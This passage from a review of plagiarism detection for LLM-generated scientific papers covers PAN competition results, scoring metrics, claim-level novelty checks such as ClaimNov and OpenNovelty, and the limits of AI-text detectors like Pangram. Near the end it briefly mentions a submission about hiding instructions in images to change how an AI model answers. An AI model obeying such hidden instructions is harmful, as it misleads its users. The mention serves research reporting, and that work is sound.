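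The organisers therefore made a looser dataset. They put three full papers into a single prompt, asked for one new paper that drew on all of them, and kept every output without errors. They used only GPT-OSS 120B, the most capable of their four generators. They corrected the results in November 2026 because the first version of the dataset included invalid papers. The corrected version has 543 papers.

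The comparison below includes *mean reciprocal rank*, which depends only on the first true source in each list. That source scores 1 if it is in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/3 in third.

| System | Recall at 10, filtered | Recall at 10, one-shot | Reciprocal rank, filtered | Reciprocal rank, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FosuAI, BM25 by chunk | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| ENGsTF, BM25 and E5 embeddings | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.876 | 0.767 |
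| BM25 baseline | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.832 | 0.570 |
| Embedding baseline | 0.445 | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.558 |

Three of the four systems found a larger share of the sources in the unfiltered papers, but all four were less likely to rank a true source first. This is because the unfiltered papers varied more. Many kept plenty of material from all three sources and were easy to trace, while others had so little that every system failed. Team JLP, which had the winning method, isn't in the comparison because it didn't submit its code, so nobody knows how well its method works on such papers.

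Some searches may have failed because the papers had too little in common with their sources. Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether every paper in the looser dataset still contains enough of its sources to count as plagiarism. The same doubt applies to one paper in the main test, for which no system found any source. The generator seems to have made that paper up, since its abstract is about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its first two sources are about turning stories into videos and about a type of image-recognition model.

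### Limits of the PAN test

Every generated paper in the competition had sources, and all of them were in the collection. In practice, an investigator does not know whether a suspect paper was reworded from a source or whether the collection includes that source. The paper may be entirely honest, or its source may be behind a paywall, in another language or in a student thesis. A ranked search returns a top result even when the collection contains no source.

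*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) announced a task in which some suspect papers would be authentic and a system would have to report that they had no source. The organisers also planned to add medical and humanities papers. The final test included no authentic papers, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. It also left out medicine and the humanities, so its results apply mainly to fields with a dense technical vocabulary. BM25 might do worse on a philosophy paper, whose terms are easier to replace.

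High recall does not mean that a search identifies plagiarism accurately. No test paper had more than four sources, so at least six of the ten papers in every top ten were not sources, even when the search found every source. Treating a high score as proof of plagiarism can also produce false positives. Guo and colleagues set a BM25 threshold for plagiarism using pairs of scientific papers, then applied it to pairs of news articles about the same event. It flagged 71% of the news pairs. Some of those articles may have copied from each other, but most of the matches probably reflect the shared subject.

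The generators are another limitation. Two of the four were small models with 8 billion parameters, and none was close to the best models of late 2026. In the main test, systems scored higher on papers from the two larger models, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5, than on those from the small ones, apparently because the small models lost more of the source material with each merge. A stronger model might preserve its sources more faithfully by default but disguise them more thoroughly on request, and PAN tested only the default case.

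### Training a search to match ideas

If a plagiarist does change the terminology, one response is to train an embedding model to ignore it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, collected 3,533 papers on language processing and 470 on marketing, along with the papers they cited. They had GPT-4o-mini summarise the main idea of each paper briefly, then write three kinds of variation on it:

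- a reworded idea, with the same content in different language
- a partial idea, with only some of the original content
- an extended idea, which adds something to the original or combines it with another idea

They then adjusted existing embedding models to place each variation closer to its original and further from other papers' ideas. The table shows how often one such model, BGE, put the original in its top five results for language-processing papers.

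| Type of variation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Partial | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Extended | 34.0% | 40.8% |

Liu and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which an ordinary embedding search ranks a paraphrase below several unrelated ideas, but their results suggest that such failures are unusual. The untrained model nearly always found the source of a plain rewording, so training could improve little. It did much better than the searches in Gupta and Pruthi's test, but its task was much easier because it only compared short summaries, in a collection of about 32,000 papers. Someone with a full suspect paper would first have to extract the right idea from it.

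Extended ideas are the hardest to trace to their source, and they are the closest to what a merged paper contains. Training helped most with these, but the model still missed the original about 59% of the time. Some of the gain may be specific to this experiment, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test examples. The model could have learned how GPT-4o-mini tends to reword text, and may do less well when another writer does the rewording.

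Liu and colleagues also tried training the search on citations, by treating a paper and the works it cites as matching pairs. For BGE, this lowered the share of originals ranked in the top five from 52.9% to 48.2% across all three types of variation. It also hurt most of the other embedding models, but greatly improved the weakest one. Papers usually cite work on the same problem, but a paper with the same idea as one it cites wouldn't normally be publishable. A search trained on citations therefore learns to find related work, which a plagiarism investigator already has plenty of.

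## How passages are matched once a source is known

A search for sources produces a ranked list of papers, most of which were not plagiarized. Before accusing anyone, an investigator has to show which passages of the suspect paper restate which passages of a paper on that list. *Text alignment* automates this comparison. It can find most paragraphs that a language model has reworded, but it also flags a lot of legitimate text.

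### From two papers to pairs of passages

Most current programs follow similar steps. Tang, Hu and Han (2025), in *Efficient Plagiarism Detection via Sentence Embeddings and FAISS-based Retrieval*, describe a simple one, which they entered in PAN's 2025 competition:

1. The program cuts both papers into chunks of six sentences and starts a new chunk every two sentences. The first chunk is sentences 1–6, the next is 3–8, and so on.
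2. It computes an embedding for each chunk.
3. For each chunk of the suspect paper, it finds the five source chunks with the closest embeddings.
4. It keeps a pair only if the cosine similarity reaches a threshold, here 0.83.
5. It merges matches that overlap or lie within 30 characters of each other, and reports where each merged passage starts and ends.

Single sentences often match by chance, so merging matches into passages needs rules. *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) joins neighbouring matches only if they come in the same order in both papers and are at most five sentences apart. Suppose sentences 12, 13 and 15 of a suspect paper match sentences 40, 41 and 42 of the source. The program reports sentences 12–15 as one passage matching 40–42. If sentence 30 of the suspect paper also matches sentence 8 of the source, the program discards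 that match because it has no neighbour. The program could also miss a paraphrase that describes the same steps in a different order, because it would not join those matches.

The threshold is harder to choose. Su and colleagues accept a pair at 0.35 with one embedding model and at 0.50 with another, both far below Tang's 0.83. These numbers aren't comparable, because embedding models differ in how high they score unrelated texts. Teams therefore choose a threshold by testing several on pairs that they already know match or don't match.

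### The PAN 2025 test

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* describes how the organisers built the task's examples. They took 100,000 preprints from across arXiv's subject categories and paired each with the paper most similar to it. In most pairs, they replaced some paragraphs of one paper with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the paraphrases. The finished collection has 78,038 pairs, of which 54,173 contain plagiarism.

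Language models made it possible to produce reworded passages on a large scale. Earlier, for PAN's 2010 collection, Potthast, Stein and colleagues paid people online to reword passages by hand, as described in *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection* (2010). Rewording about 500 words took half an hour and cost 50 cents, and the project collected 4,000 passages this way.

The 2025 pairs have three levels of severity. Paraphrases replace 20–40% of a paper's paragraphs at the low level, 40–60% at the medium level and 70–100% at the high level.

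The organisers also used three prompts. In the simple one, meant for 60% of the paraphrases, they only asked the model to paraphrase for a professional audience. In the default prompt, they asked for new sentence structures and added, "The less token overlap, the better." In the complex prompt, they asked for a complete rewording and included the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

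Another 18,939 pairs are controls, in which a model reworded some of the suspect paper's own paragraphs without drawing on the other paper. The organisers also added such paragraphs to about half of the plagiarised papers. Without this legitimate rewording, every model-written paragraph in the test would be plagiarised, and a program could score well just by recognising a model's style. It would then wrongly flag authors who had used a language model to polish their own prose. The last 4,926 pairs are unaltered.

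### Scoring a match

According to PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* page, entrants report the position and length of each reused passage in both papers, and scoring is by character. *Recall* is the share of the copied text that a program flags, and *precision* is the share of the flagged text that was copied.

*Granularity* is the average number of separate detections per copied passage, counting only passages that the program found at all. The ideal value is 1. A program that reports one passage as five fragments leaves its user to piece them together, which Potthast and colleagues observed in commercial software. They combined the three measures into a score called *plagdet*:

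> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
>
> plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

If granularity is 1, the divisor is 1 and plagdet equals F1. If granularity is 3, the divisor is 2 and plagdet is half of F1. The logarithm makes the penalty smaller than dividing by granularity itself, which would cut the score to a third.

The best system in the 2025 test was a baseline that the organisers added afterwards, which applied the Linq embedding model to whole paragraphs. It had a recall of 0.82, a precision of 0.58 and a granularity of 1.15. The recall and precision give an F1 of 0.679, and dividing that by log₂(1 + 1.15) = 1.104 gives a plagdet score of 0.615. The organisers report 0.61, a difference due to rounding.

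These figures are *micro-averages*, which pool the characters from all passages, giving longer passages more weight. A *macro-average* gives every passage equal weight. The organisers consider macro-averages more informative for this collection. Linq's precision falls to 0.45 and its plagdet to 0.53 when macro-averaged.

### What the programs found

The table gives micro-averages for all the systems. Its last column shows how they did on PAN's older 2012 dataset.

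| System | Recall | Precision | Granularity | Plagdet | Plagdet, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Yukino: averaged word vectors | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.49 | not run |
| Su and colleagues: three similarity measures | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Tang and colleagues: E5 embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Baseline: Qwen2 embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
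| Baseline: Llama embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Jrluo: word filters, then a classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Baseline from 2012: word overlap | 0.08 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The 2012 baseline looks for identical runs of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and punctuation. It found 8% of the copied text, a tenth of what Linq found, because it missed paraphrases. Its precision was about the same as Linq's, so the passages it flagged were no more likely to be false accusations.

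Yukino, the best of the four teams, used GloVe, a 2014 model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Semantic Similarity and Overlap Ratio Optimized for Generated Plagiarism Detection* that Yukino's program averages these lists over a sentence and combines the result with a count of shared words. It then discards any passage that is shorter than 190 characters or has fewer than 36% of its words in the source. Those rules probably helped Yukino achieve higher precision than Tang, which used newer embeddings. But they would also discard the reworded image-filtering passage, which is 160 characters long and shares no distinctive words with its source.

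More thorough rewording was harder to detect. Almost every system found more of the paraphrases from the simple prompt, and every system did worst on those from the complex one. *Team jr at Generative Plagiarism Detection 2025* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the jrluo program's recall on practice data was 0.39 for the simple prompt, 0.26 for the default one and 0.21 for the complex one. Part of this decline occurred because the team required more shared wording before considering a match in the two harder groups. The program's overall recall was 0.18, lower than in any of the three groups, so the order of these figures is more reliable than their exact values.

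A more serious problem was that the programs also flagged honestly reworded text, which was included as a control. All four teams' programs flagged a smaller share of it than of the copied text, but the gap was modest, up to 20%. Tang's program, which found 57% of the copied text, must still have flagged a good deal of honest writing. The Qwen2 and Llama baselines flagged the honest text more often than the copied text, in Llama's case about twice as often.

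The organisers suggest this happened because the two papers in each pair were similar to begin with. That explains why a program might flag a control, but not why it would flag controls more often than copies. Either way, a match from such a program is poor evidence that anyone copied.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

On the 2012 dataset, most systems' scores fell sharply, and the old baseline came first. Tang's system found only 3% of the copied text and Su's only 1%, apparently because their thresholds were too strict for the older documents. Qwen2 found 49%, but its precision was 0.04, so 96% of the text it flagged had not been copied. A threshold that separates copied from original paragraphs in one collection may be useless in another.

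Linq's low score has a different cause. It reported each passage in about eight pieces, and the penalty for that cut its plagdet to 0.17. Its recall of 0.45 and precision of 0.71 give an F1 of 0.55, slightly better than the old baseline's 0.52. The organisers had set it up to compare paragraphs, which they say was the wrong unit for the older data. An editor could still have used its matches, though piecing them together would have taken some patience.

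Some scores in the 2025 data were also lower on the hidden test pairs than on the practice pairs that teams could see. Yukino's recall dropped from 0.73 to 0.50. The recall of the 2012 baseline, which nobody had tuned to the new data, dropped from 0.11 to 0.08, so the test pairs were probably harder. Harder pairs don't explain why the precision of Tang's program fell from 0.70 to 0.33, since the baseline's precision barely changed. Tang's team had adjusted the program's settings on the practice pairs, and the settings may have fit those pairs too closely.

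A journal that buys or builds an alignment program should set its threshold using papers from its own field, including honest papers on the same topic. In PAN's 2014 competition, most entrants scored above 0.8 on plagdet, PAN's combined measure of detection performance. Scores were lower in 2025, but the organisers can't tell whether the task was harder or the programs were simpler.

### Asking a language model to judge

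Another approach is to show both texts to a language model and ask whether one restates the other. An early test used *PlagBench*, a 2024 collection of reworded abstracts, stories and news items. Lee and colleagues gave five models 810 pairs of texts and asked them to label each pair as verbatim copying, paraphrase, summary or no plagiarism. To make the pairs without plagiarism hard to classify, they had a model write a new text from the source's first two sentences and two of its keywords.

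GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the five, correctly labelled 99% of the verbatim copies and between 82% and 100% of the paraphrases, depending on which model had written them, but only 16–18% of the summaries. When the models mislabelled a summary, they usually called it a paraphrase, which would matter little to an editor who only wants to know whether the text was copied. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged about 10% of the innocent pairs. At that rate, comparing one honest text with twenty similarly close ones would produce about two false accusations.

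Two commercial checkers, GPTZero and Prepostseo, caught at most 20% of the paraphrases from any model. The comparison with the language models isn't quite fair, because those models were given the source and the checkers may have had to find it online. GPTZero caught only 37% of verbatim copies, which suggests it often failed to find the source.

The models in *PlagBench* are now old, and newer ones have done well on longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, recognised most of Gupta and Pruthi's disguised proposals when given the source paper, though that test included no pairs without plagiarism.

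In 2026, Guo and colleagues gave language models pairs of whole documents and asked for the same four labels. They cut the middle out of documents that were too long, though research papers often describe their methods there. Some prompts included two worked examples. The example without plagiarism paired a sentence about coral reefs with one about the history of railways, which gives a model little help in judging papers that cover the same subject without plagiarism.

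### Copying without a matching passage

An alignment program reports the same match whether or not the suspect paper cites its source, so a person still has to check for credit by reading the reference list and the text around the passage. PAN's 2025 scoring didn't test for citations.

The test also made copying unusually easy to locate. Each plagiarised paragraph restated one paragraph of a known source, and the organisers had inserted it into an existing paper. They concede that real plagiarists seldom work this way, and that paragraphs from different papers can't be swapped so easily. When a model writes a new paper from several sources, it may combine points from two of them in one paragraph or spread a single point over several pages. Bevendorff and colleagues argue that the exact boundaries of a copied passage matter less as rewording improves, and entrants in the 2026 competition had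 to find sources instead.

Even a perfect alignment program would find no matches between the imagined speech-recognition paper and the image-recognition paper whose filtering method it takes, because no paragraph in one restates a paragraph in the other. An investigator would have to compare the two papers' claimed contributions.

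## How contributions are compared when no passage matches

When no passages match, a program can reduce each paper to a short list of claimed contributions and compare the lists. Researchers developed this approach, *claim-level comparison*, to judge whether work is new, not whether its authors credited earlier work.

### From a paper to a list of claims

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, describe ClaimNov, a program that checks research proposals, mainly those written by AI systems. It compares a proposal with a fixed pool of earlier papers in five steps:

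1. **Extract claims.** GPT-4o-mini lists the proposal's contributions, usually two or three. It labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. It also does this for the abstract of every paper in the pool.
2. **Find similar claims.** For each claim, the program uses embeddings to find the closest earlier claims of the same type, with at most one from each paper. It takes about 10 from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.
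3. **Rate the coverage.** GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A rating of 1 means the claims are unrelated, 2 that they share only a topic, 3 that important details differ, 4 that only minor details are missing, and 5 that the earlier claim covers the new one completely.
4. **Combine the ratings.** A formula turns them into a novelty score between 0 and 1.
5. **Reach a verdict.** Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and up to eight abstracts. It rejects the proposal if one earlier paper has the same core problem and the same core approach, and it names that paper.

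Matching claims by type makes the search more accurate. In a test on papers whose reviewers had named an earlier source, it raised the share of these sources that appeared in the top ten results from 52% to 78%.

### What a single score can hide

To combine the ratings for one claim, ClaimNov sorts them from highest to lowest and rescales each to a number *e* between 0 and 1. Each match counts half as much as the one before it:

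> e = (rating − 1) / 4
>
> coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The novelty score then combines the claims. Problems have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1:

> novelty = 1 − (sum of weight × coverage) / (sum of weights)

Suppose the imagined speech-recognition paper claims that both its problem and its method are new. The problem is learning from badly transcribed recordings, and the method is to discard clips that two recognisers transcribe differently. Each claim has only three matches here, to keep the arithmetic short.

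| Claim | Ratings | Rescaled | Coverage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 5, 3, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) / 1.75 = 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Problem | 2, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 / 1.75 = 0.143 | 0.4 |

> novelty = 1 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.143) / 0.6 = 0.65

The paper looks fairly new even though an earlier paper fully covers its method, partly because the formula gives the problem twice the weight of the method. Swapping the two weights would lower the score to 0.45.

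Averaging over several matches also hides copying. If one paper out of ten fully covers a claim and the other nine are unrelated, the claim's coverage is only about 0.5. A method taken from a single obscure paper can therefore look newer than one that many papers share, even though the obscure paper's authors have the stronger case for credit.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues looked for a threshold that would separate new work from old and didn't find a good one. They compared claims that reviewers had called new with claims they had called established. When GPT-4o-mini rated the claims, a new claim scored higher than an established one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They therefore leave the decision to the stronger model, which is given the individual ratings as well as their average.

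### Disguised copies

To test ClaimNov on reworded work, Liu, Zhao and colleagues took 95 papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The papers first appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the models' training data. Sonnet 4.6 turned each abstract into four research proposals, each harder to recognise than the last:

- the same content, presented as a plan for future work
- a thorough paraphrase
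- a version with a new motivation, reordered contributions and no name for the method
- a version with an unrelated-looking title, a different starting point and no exact figures

ClaimNov compared each proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the source. It rejected 367 of the 380 proposals (97%) and named the right source for 366. When the researchers removed the source from the pool, it rejected only 18, so most of the rejections depended on the source.

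One of the hardest disguised proposals to detect was a reworded paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The original paper closely matched three of the proposal's four claims, with a rating of 4 on each. The fourth claim, about testing the method on both language models and robots, had no close match, which raised the novelty score to 0.52. Sonnet 4.6 still rejected the proposal because one paper covered all its core claims.

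The researchers also tested how often ClaimNov wrongly rejects new ideas. They had Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared the ideas with earlier and later work. The researchers then selected 400 ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in the later work and none that appeared in the earlier work. ClaimNov rejected six of these, a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

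An investigator would probably get worse results than these. ClaimNov caught 35 of 40 of the hardest disguises, but only 28 when the pool was enlarged to about 200 papers, and a real search would cover far more. Sonnet 4.6 also judged disguises it had written itself. Two open models, which are generally weaker, rejected 83% and 88% of the copies when they judged the same evidence.

ClaimNov did much worse on ideas that repeated earlier work but had not been disguised. Opus 4.6 had matched several hundred of the generated ideas to earlier papers that did the same thing, and ClaimNov rejected only 72 (18%) of the 407 it checked. Some of the matches were wrong, since people who checked 15 agreed with only 9. But a version of ClaimNov that retrieved fewer claims rejected just one of those nine.

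People also checked 45 of the 400 supposedly new ideas and judged that 17 of them had been done in earlier papers. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17. Its false alarm rate is therefore low partly because it accepts almost everything except near-complete copies. This matters for accidental reuse, because a model that repeats a paper by accident may reproduce only part of it.

### Catching copies without rejecting new work

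Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on seven existing novelty checks, most of them from AI research systems. They gave every check the same pools and used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge wherever a check needed one.

| Check | Basis for rejection | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with source removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' check | Any of five close papers has the same problem and approach | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
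| The AI Scientist | A model's decision after up to ten searches | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | A model's decision after reading ten close papers | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | An originality rating of 3 or less out of 5 | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| Chain of Ideas | A model's decision after up to three searches | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | Shared keywords and similar titles | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
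| ScholarEval | A low average score against eight close papers | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | A model's decision after reading the rated claims | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most of the checks that caught nearly every copy also rejected many new ideas. Si and colleagues' check caught all 380 copies, but it rejected almost as many proposals when the source wasn't among the papers being compared, so its rejections are weak evidence of copying. The same check had discarded only about 1% of proposals in its original pipeline. It was probably stricter here because the judging model was newer and the comparison papers were close to the proposal.

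AutoResearchClaw has the same weakness as text matching. It caught 90% of the most lightly disguised copies and none of the others. ScholarEval's result is less informative because its developers set no pass mark, so the researchers had to choose one. With the mark that worked best on the test data, it would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the new ideas.

Chain of Ideas judges each proposal as a whole, yet it did about as well as ClaimNov overall, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the larger pools, Chain of Ideas caught 35 of the 40 hardest disguises, while ClaimNov caught 28. But Chain of Ideas also rejected eight of them when the source was removed, while ClaimNov rejected one. In a small trial with pools of about 180 papers, Chain of Ideas cost 4.7 cents per accepted idea and ClaimNov cost 8.7 cents.

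These results don't show that a program needs to compare separate claims to recognise a complete copy, but the list of claims did reduce false alarms. When Sonnet 4.6 read the eight closest abstracts instead of the rated claims, it rejected 11.8% of the new ideas. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if any earlier paper already contained its central claim, caught every copy but rejected 56.8% of the new ideas.

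### When only one contribution is borrowed

A paper can take one contribution from an earlier source and add new ones of its own. To imitate this, Liu, Zhao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 work a contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 new ideas. Because most of the content was new, they wanted a check to accept each idea but still name the earlier paper.

ClaimNov accepted 91 of the 100, compared with 76 for Chain of Ideas. But identifying the source matters more to someone investigating uncredited reuse, and ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for only 25. A plain BM25 search using the whole proposal as its query did so for 74. This was easy for BM25 because the proposals stated the borrowed contribution explicitly.

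The first step seems to be the weak point, because GPT-4o-mini often missed the borrowed contribution or merged it with another claim. When it did list the contribution separately, the ratings were reliable. Across the 100 proposals, 15 earlier papers received a rating of 4 or 5, and 13 of them were the true source. When BM25 was used to identify the source and ClaimNov to reach the verdict, 67 proposals were both accepted and matched to the right paper.

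Checks like Chain of Ideas name an earlier paper only when they reject a proposal, so an author whose proposal passes doesn't learn what to cite. ClaimNov lists the closest earlier work for every claim, whatever the verdict, and an honest author could use that list to find missing citations.

The researchers also tested ClaimNov on real disputes. They found 160 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 for which a reviewer had apparently named an earlier paper that contained one of the contributions. ClaimNov ranked that paper first for 21% of the submissions, while an embedding search on the whole proposal did so for 37%.

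Annotators examined 100 pairs of papers and found that only 40 involved both a genuine dispute and the right earlier paper. The researchers could test ClaimNov on 36 of those 40. It found the earlier paper and gave it a rating of at least 3 in 15 of the 36, so it missed more than half even among correctly labeled pairs.

ICLR had accepted 62 of the 160 submissions, so a paper can evidently be worth publishing even if a reviewer thinks one of its contributions already exists.

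### Comparing full papers

ClaimNov reads only abstracts, so it would miss a method described only in the body of a paper. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares full texts. In this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts up to three contributions from a submission and writes several search queries for each. It is instructed to use the field's usual terms and avoid names that the authors invented. This could help in cases like the "resonance graph", where an invented name concealed a familiar method.

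The system keeps up to ten earlier papers for each contribution and compares the submission with them one at a time. It reports that the earlier paper can refute the authors' claim to be first, that it can't, or that the comparison is unclear. To support a refutation, Sonnet 4.5 must quote both papers, and a separate program checks that the quotations appear in them. If it can't find the quotations, the system withdraws the refutation. Zhang and colleagues accept that the system will miss some overlaps this way, because they consider a false accusation more harmful.

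An editor can check these quotations, unlike a bare novelty score. But even genuine quotations may not support the model's conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and published the reports, but they have not yet measured its accuracy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified imitation that read abstracts and searched with BM25. When it rejected a proposal only if earlier work covered all its contributions, it rejected 379 of the 380 disguised copies and 11.5% of the new ideas. When one covered contribution was enough, it rejected 55.8% of the new ideas. OpenNovelty itself might do better or worse, since it reads whole papers and uses a different search engine.

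OpenNovelty can't reliably interpret equations, and it ignores figures, tables and pseudocode. It would have trouble with the speech paper, whose authors hid the filtering method in three pages of equations. A separate step looks for plagiarized passages and labels them as direct copying or paraphrase. But its instructions require at least 30 consecutive matching words for either label, so it would miss a real paraphrase.

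Some systems use the submission's citations to find earlier work. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) describes one that collects the papers a submission cites, and then the papers that those cite. This method misses a source that the authors left out unless a paper they did cite refers to it. The system partly compensates by also searching about 32,000 contributions from accepted ICLR papers.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) combines a submission's citations with a keyword search for uncited papers. The keyword search alone recovered only 32% of the ten papers that the full system ranked highest. A plagiarist who removes the citations that would reveal the copying would therefore make this system's task much harder.

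### Agreement with human reviewers

A novelty check can agree with reviewers about whether a paper is new and still fail to find the right source. Afzal and colleagues tested their system on 182 ICLR 2025 submissions. It reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while pairs of human reviewers agreed 62.8% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the system's performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, condensed the reviewers' comments into the reference answers and judged whether the two agreed. The researchers had also designed the system's instructions by studying reviews of the same 182 papers.

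One submission described a way to hide instructions in an image to change how an AI model answers questions about it. The human reviewer considered the method a small advance on a 2023 paper by Bailey and colleagues, and wanted the authors to acknowledge the overlap more clearly. The system also called the advance small, but it named two different papers as the closest earlier work. That is a fairly good result for a decision about novelty, but it would be a failure in a plagiarism investigation because the investigator would compare the submission with the wrong papers.

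Novelty scores can also be less informative than they look. Tian and Liang tested NoveltyScope on 50 papers rated from 1 to 5 based on reviewers' assessments, with ten papers at each level. Its best version was off by 1.16 points on average, only slightly better than the 1.2 points that would result from giving every paper a 3.

### Why low novelty isn't plagiarism

If a novelty check finds the same contribution in an earlier paper, a finding of plagiarism still requires evidence that the authors took it from there without credit. A paper that repeats an experiment to see whether it still works, or makes a minor improvement to an existing method, has little novelty, but it isn't plagiarism if it credits the original work.

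NoveltyScope's report on HiCLIP, a paper on models that link images to text, flagged an overlap with an earlier paper, Tree Transformer. But the passage it quoted from HiCLIP as evidence describes how that paper relates to Tree Transformer, so the connection had not been hidden. Tian and Liang also point out that the overlap concerned only the part of HiCLIP that handles text, not the part that handles images or the way the two parts fit together.

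Most of these systems don't check whether a paper credits the earlier work. The proposals that ClaimNov reads have no reference lists, and OpenNovelty removes the references before it compares two papers. OpenNovelty is instructed to judge only whether the authors were the first to make a contribution. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a report as the only reason for a desk rejection, and ask users to check every refutation against the earlier paper.

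Afzal and colleagues' system comes closest to what a plagiarism investigation needs. It extracts the sentences in which a submission cites earlier papers, then uses GPT-4.1 to compare the submission's description of each paper with the actual overlap between the two. The comparison could reveal that a submission never cites its source, or cites it only for something minor, as one First Proof solution did with Schwartz's paper. But the researchers measured agreement about novelty, so nobody knows how reliably the system finds missing credit.

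A novelty check can also pass a plagiarized paper. For their work on training a search to match ideas, Liu, Yang and colleagues wrote a scale on which a reworded copy scores 0 and an entirely different idea scores 1. Applying a known approach in a new context scores 0.7, which they call high novelty. The speech paper might well score 0.7 because it applies the image paper's method to recordings, but it should still have cited the image paper.

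The hospital team that cleaned its X-ray data with the image paper's method would be even harder to catch, because it doesn't claim to have invented the method. A program that extracts only claimed contributions would never compare the method with anything. Comparing every method a paper uses would solve this problem, but it would also produce matches for standard techniques that need no citation.

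## What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

An AI-text detector is a classifier, a program trained on examples to tell AI-generated text from human writing. Some conferences and journals now reject papers largely because of a detector's score, so authors and editors need to know what the score measures.

### How Pangram scores a paper

Pangram is a commercial detector. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, used it to screen submissions and described the process in a blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*:

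1. Pangram divides the paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words.
2. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text.
3. It flags every window with a probability above 0.75.
4. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram has flagged.

Pangram divides a 9,000-word paper into about 30 windows. If it flags 24 of them, the paper scores 80%. This doesn't mean that a model wrote 80% of the words, because a flagged window may also contain human writing. It also doesn't mean that there is an 80% chance the authors used AI.

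Early detectors were inaccurate. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit of four detectors, suggests that an institution first decide what share of human writing it can tolerate wrongly flagging as AI-generated, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that limit. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, Pangram was the only detector to meet the researchers' standard on text from all four language models they tested. Even at a limit of 0.5%, a conference that received 1,000 human-written papers could wrongly flag five of them.

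### Why a detector can't test for plagiarism

The imagined hospital team used another paper's method without credit but wrote its own text, so Pangram would probably score its paper near zero. The imagined researcher who had a language model draft an original, fully cited paper could get 100%. Both scores would be correct about who wrote the text, but an editor who treated them as a plagiarism test would clear the plagiarized paper instead of the original one.

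A detector would probably give a high score to a model's paraphrase of someone else's paper, but also to a model's paraphrase of the author's own draft. For this reason, PAN's organisers included honestly reworded paragraphs in their 2025 test.

Two newspaper articles show how AI-text detectors can affect people who make their own arguments. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* essay on tariffs that the economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten. The detector Pangram gave it a score above 70%. The mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova used AI to edit an article on university admissions, which scored 33%. Hausmann had unknowingly broken the newspaper's rule against using AI in writing, but Stankova had broken no rule. Neither score was evidence that the argument came from someone else.

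Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares the company's product to a metal detector, whose alarm leads to a search rather than an arrest. It advises teachers to look at a flagged student's revision history and ask how well the student understands the material. ICLR has similarly used detectors to select papers for people to examine, but the NeurIPS position paper track rejected some papers on a detector's score alone.

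### The NeurIPS position paper track

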